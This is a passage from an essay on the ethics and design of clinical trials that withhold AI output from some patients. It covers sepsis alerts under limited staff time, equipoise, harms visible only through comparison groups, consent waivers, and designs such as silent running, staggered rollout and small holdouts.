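Stanford's estimate amounts to about one death per 170 patients, and Critical Care Reviews gives one per 206 for SCREEN. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Stanford's covers only patients who triggered an alert and SCREEN's covers everyone admitted. The range around Stanford's estimate is too wide for the trial to show that withholding did no harm.

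### When every place is taken

The value of an alert depends on whether anybody has time to respond, but these calculations treat it as fixed. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people who might need a service such as a follow-up examination. Each has a 10% chance of requesting it unprompted and a 60% chance after an alert. Their risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the algorithm ranks them perfectly. If requests exceed the number of places, places are assigned at random.

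If the service alerts the 40 people at highest risk, it receives 24 requests from them and 6 from the other 60 people, 30 in total. With 40 places, 10 go unused, and the service should alert 60 people instead. With 10 places, 20 requests go unmet, and it should alert only 30 people. The last column of this table follows from the same assumptions if a person's risk is the chance that they need the service.

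| Places | People alerted | Requests | People served who need the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 10 | 5.0 |
| 40 | Top 40 | 30 | 21.0 |
| 40 | Top 60 | 40 | 26.0 |
| 10 | None | 10 | 5.0 |
| 10 | Top 40 | 30 | 7.0 |
| 10 | Top 30 | 25 | 7.1 |
| 10 | All 100 | 60 | 5.0 |

With 40 places, withholding the best set of alerts means that 21 fewer people who need the service get it. With 10 places, the same algorithm gets the service to about 2 more people who need it than sending no alerts would, and alerting everyone doesn't increase the number at all.

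Some people are worse off even when the overall gain is 2. Without alerts, the 70 people at lower risk make 7 requests and get 7 places. When the top 30 receive alerts, there are 18 other requests for the same places, and the lower-risk group gets only 2.8 on average. About 1.5 people in that group who needed the service lose it, while about 3.6 people in the high-risk group gain it. Similarly, on a ward where staff are fully occupied, showing an alert for one patient can take care away from another.

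Chan and colleagues also simulated sepsis alerts with records from 85,160 stays at eight New York hospitals. In the simulation, one physician assistant watched 200 patients and could check between 10 and 100 of them per shift. The assistant reached up to 40% fewer patients with sepsis when alerts flagged a fixed 20% or 40% of patients than when they used the best threshold. When the assistant had little time, the best threshold for Epic's model flagged only the 8% of patients with the highest risk scores. Another model then did better than Epic's despite its lower AUC (0.806 against 0.826), because it was more accurate near the thresholds a busy ward would use.

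The size of these gains is uncertain, because the 10% and 60% came from a clinical collaborator's judgement. The simulation also counted timely checks on patients with sepsis, and the trials above give little reason to assume that each extra check benefits patients much. Whatever the exact figures, a hospital that sets a high threshold is already withholding the AI's warning from most patients, usually without calling it an experiment.

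A trial therefore measures the effect of withholding AI only at its own staffing level. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (2024) uses a queueing model to show that adding patients without adding staff can shrink an intervention's effect so much that a larger trial has less power to detect it. Readers often cannot judge how serious this problem was because, as Mann notes, most trials that might have it report little or nothing about how stretched their resources were.

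### What equipoise permits

*The ethics of clinical trials* describes a conflict in every randomised trial. Patients should receive the best proven care whenever feasible, but randomisation gives some of them the treatment that turns out to be worse. The usual answer is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* gives ethics committees the test of whether expert practitioners would still disagree if the evidence were widely known. The committee must also check that the control group would not receive substandard care.

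The test concerns the state of the evidence, so researchers may run a trial even if they expect the AI to help. The SCREEN team planned for a fall in mortality from 3.13% to 2.46%. Had they known this would happen, the trial would have meant leaving about 205 people on the silent wards to die, and no committee should have allowed it. But in their protocol, Arabi and colleagues also cited randomised trials in which alerts had made no difference, and a study that linked an alert to more antibiotic use and more *C. difficile* infections. Experts who knew this evidence could reasonably disagree about whether the alerts would help.

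According to *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (2025), the Surviving Sepsis Campaign strongly recommends that hospitals screen for sepsis, although the effect of screening on mortality is uncertain. The recommendation does not remove that uncertainty, and staff on SCREEN's silent wards went on looking for sepsis as they had before. Both points count against the objection that a ward with silent alerts falls below the recommended standard.

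Equipoise no longer justifies withholding AI once researchers have shown a benefit, but deciding what they have shown is difficult. MASAI, for example, settled the question for screening programmes that mainly want to save radiologists' time, but not for those that want fewer interval cancers. A benefit shown at one hospital may also be uncertain at another, particularly for an alert, since its value depends on who is free to respond. Hospitals could use that argument to withhold AI forever, so they should have to name a specific reason for doubt, such as fewer nurses or a different version of the software.

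Some ethicists think control patients deserve more than usual care. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* quotes the concern that these patients may bear the burden of data collection without receiving any benefit, and describes how trials can give them a minimal version of the intervention or the full version later. In a silent-alert trial the burden is slight, because the software uses data that staff record anyway. If experts do not know whether the warning helps, hiding it does not deprive the patient of anything shown to be useful, though computing a warning and hiding it may still seem worse than never computing it.

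### Harm that nobody sees

Showing the AI's output to everyone also has a drawback, because the hospital then has no comparison group against which to detect harm. The kidney specialist F. Perry Wilson gives an example in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (BMJ, 2021). Wilson's team had seen doctors miss acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, so they built a pop-up alert for it and tested it in a randomised trial at six hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, more patients died with the alert than without it.

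The team checked that they had not swapped the two groups, then looked for a cause, such as too much fluid or too few tests. They reviewed every death in those two hospitals and found only ordinary causes, such as heart failure, cancer and sepsis. Wilson accepts that the result may be due to chance, since it comes from a subgroup. But if the harm was real, nobody could have found it by examining the patients who died, because it appeared only in the comparison with patients whose doctors had not seen the alert.

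Hospitals seldom make such comparisons. In *Researchers and IRBs reconsider minimal risk after trial results*, Wilson says that hospitals introduce the vast majority of alerts in electronic records without rigorous evidence. The Stanford hospital was making such a comparison but stopped when it ended its trial early.

A hospital can discover some problems with an AI model without withholding its output. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that independent researchers tested Epic's widely used sepsis model and found that it missed two thirds of cases (33% sensitivity) and that about seven of every eight alerts were false (12% positive predictive value). These figures show that the model was inaccurate, but not whether patients would have been better off without it. In the emergency department trial described earlier, patients whose staff saw alerts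 from an Epic sepsis model received antibiotics sooner.

### Consent, and alerts that nobody sees

Researchers usually ask patients before enrolling them in a trial, but in many trials of AI output they do not. Rethinking Clinical Trials, an online guide to trials in ordinary care, quotes four conditions for waiving consent from the US regulations: the research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights and welfare, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and participants must receive further information afterwards where appropriate.

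Wilson's team argued that an alert containing only information already in the record must pose minimal risk, and the ethics committee agreed. They also argued that asking for consent would ruin the comparison, because they could hardly tell control patients about a study of kidney injury and expect them not to mention it to their doctors. A trial's size can be another reason not to ask for consent. Rethinking Clinical Trials describes the LIRE trial, in which researchers added a note to spine imaging reports about how common each finding is in people without back pain. The trial had about 250,000 patients, and the researchers had no easy way to ask them all.

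SC CTSI's *Waiver of Informed Consent Language*, sample wording from a research institute in California, argues that if a hospital may introduce a quality improvement for everyone without consent, it should also be allowed to introduce it for a random half, because randomisation yields better information at no extra risk. This seems partly right, since refusing Wilson's trial would not have protected patients if the hospitals had then shown the alert to everyone. But the argument assumes that introducing the alert for everyone was acceptable, and Wilson's results cast doubt on that. Wilson finds it strange that hospitals might be free to use an alert with no real oversight but unable to study it rigorously. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) likewise warns that research on AI used in health care may escape ethics review.

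The case for waiving consent is stronger when both arms of a trial are already in common use. *Waivers and alterations to consent in pragmatic clinical trials* considers trials that compare standard treatments, some of which may pose minimal risk or even benefit participants overall. A new AI program does not obviously belong in that category. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* reports that investigators in trials of AI that screens for diabetic eye disease were unsure how to apply the usual principles on consent and weighing benefits against risks.

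MGH AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that researchers should at least tell patients about a trial that may affect their care, because patients cannot see the AI and may otherwise take part without knowing it. Very few women opted out of MASAI, which suggests that telling patients need not ruin a trial. A sepsis patient may be too ill to read a leaflet, but a hospital could tell everyone on admission that it is testing an alert. This would not reveal who is in which group, or that a particular patient has triggered an alert.

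A trial that hides alerts also needs rules for what staff and researchers may do for patients in the silent group. Staff must remain free to diagnose and treat sepsis on their own judgement, as they were in SCREEN. It is harder to decide what a researcher who sees a hidden alert should do. At Stanford, the study staff could view silent alerts only in retrospect, so nobody had to choose between following the protocol and helping a patient. If someone does watch in real time, the protocol could allow her to warn the ward about extreme scores, or allow a worried doctor to ask for the hidden output. Either rule protects patients but shrinks the measured effect, because the patients whose output is revealed are probably those for whom it matters most, and they should still be counted in the silent group.

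### Designs that withhold less

Researchers can limit what control patients lose, but each way of doing so gives up some information.

| Design | Who goes without AI output | What researchers can no longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running before launch | Everyone, for a limited time | Any effect on clinicians or patients |
| Staggered rollout in random order | Each ward until its turn | The effect without a model of changes over time; any effect that takes longer than the rollout to appear |
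| Interim safety analyses | The control group, until the trial ends or stops early | After an early stop, slow outcomes and rare harms |
| Small random holdout | A few per cent of patients | How clinicians who had never used AI would perform |
| Withholding only uncertain predictions | Some or all patients with such predictions | The effect of showing confident predictions, and so the overall average |
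| AI after a recorded first reading | Nobody, by the time of the decision | The effect of having AI from the start, including any time saved |

Running a model silently before launch can keep clinicians from using one that doesn't work. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts a blocked kidney in infants. Its AUC had been 0.90 in development, but when researchers ran it silently on new patients, it fell to 0.50. That is no better than chance, so patients lost nothing by going without the output during this first silent period. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes such trials as low-risk but says there are no formal guidelines for running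 them.

A staggered rollout eventually gives every ward the alert, and if a hospital can train only a few wards at a time, the trial doesn't make patients wait longer than they would have anyway. In SCREEN's planned schedule, the first five wards had silent alerts for one of ten periods and the last five for nine. Overall, half of all ward-periods were silent, the same as in an ordinary trial with two equal groups. The order in which wards get the alert should be random. HealthDay (2019) reports that a London hospital network introduced a sepsis alert in phases and found 24% lower odds of death where staff could see it, but the order wasn't randomised, so differences between the sites could explain part of that result.

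Interim analyses work best for outcomes that appear quickly. MASAI's interim analysis, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as evidence that detection had not declined, came too early to draw conclusions about interval cancers. Wilson's interim analysis found no significant harm at the halfway point, but the two hospitals where more patients later died with the alert had not yet joined. SCREEN's protocol ruled out interim analyses because of how the alerts were introduced.

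A small holdout lets a hospital keep checking the AI after adopting it. Suppose a trial individually randomises 60,000 patients into two equal groups, so that 30,000 go without the AI. By a standard calculation, a 5% holdout would need about 316,000 patients to be as precise, but only about 16,000 of them would go without the AI. The hospital would have to wait longer for a result, because it would need about five times as many patients. It can easily automate the assignment, for example by deriving it from each patient's identification number.

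During a holdout, staff who are used to alerts may take the absence of one as a sign that the patient is well, as mammography readers did with unmarked cancers. The screen should therefore state that the AI is off for this patient. Otherwise, the holdout would measure the effect of false reassurance as well as the effect of losing the AI.

In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did worse when they saw the AI's uncertain predictions. If that holds elsewhere, withholding only those predictions should do the least harm. Equipoise is also easiest to defend for these cases. But a reader who knows the rule can infer from a blank screen that the AI was unsure. Hiding a few confident predictions at random would make the blank screen less informative, though the patients whose predictions were hidden would lose some benefit.

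The last design delays the AI's result without denying it to anyone. ScreenTrustCAD, for example, held the result back until the consensus meeting. A delay is suitable for a mammogram, which will look the same an hour later, but a sepsis alert held until the doctor has recorded her own opinion may arrive too late to help.
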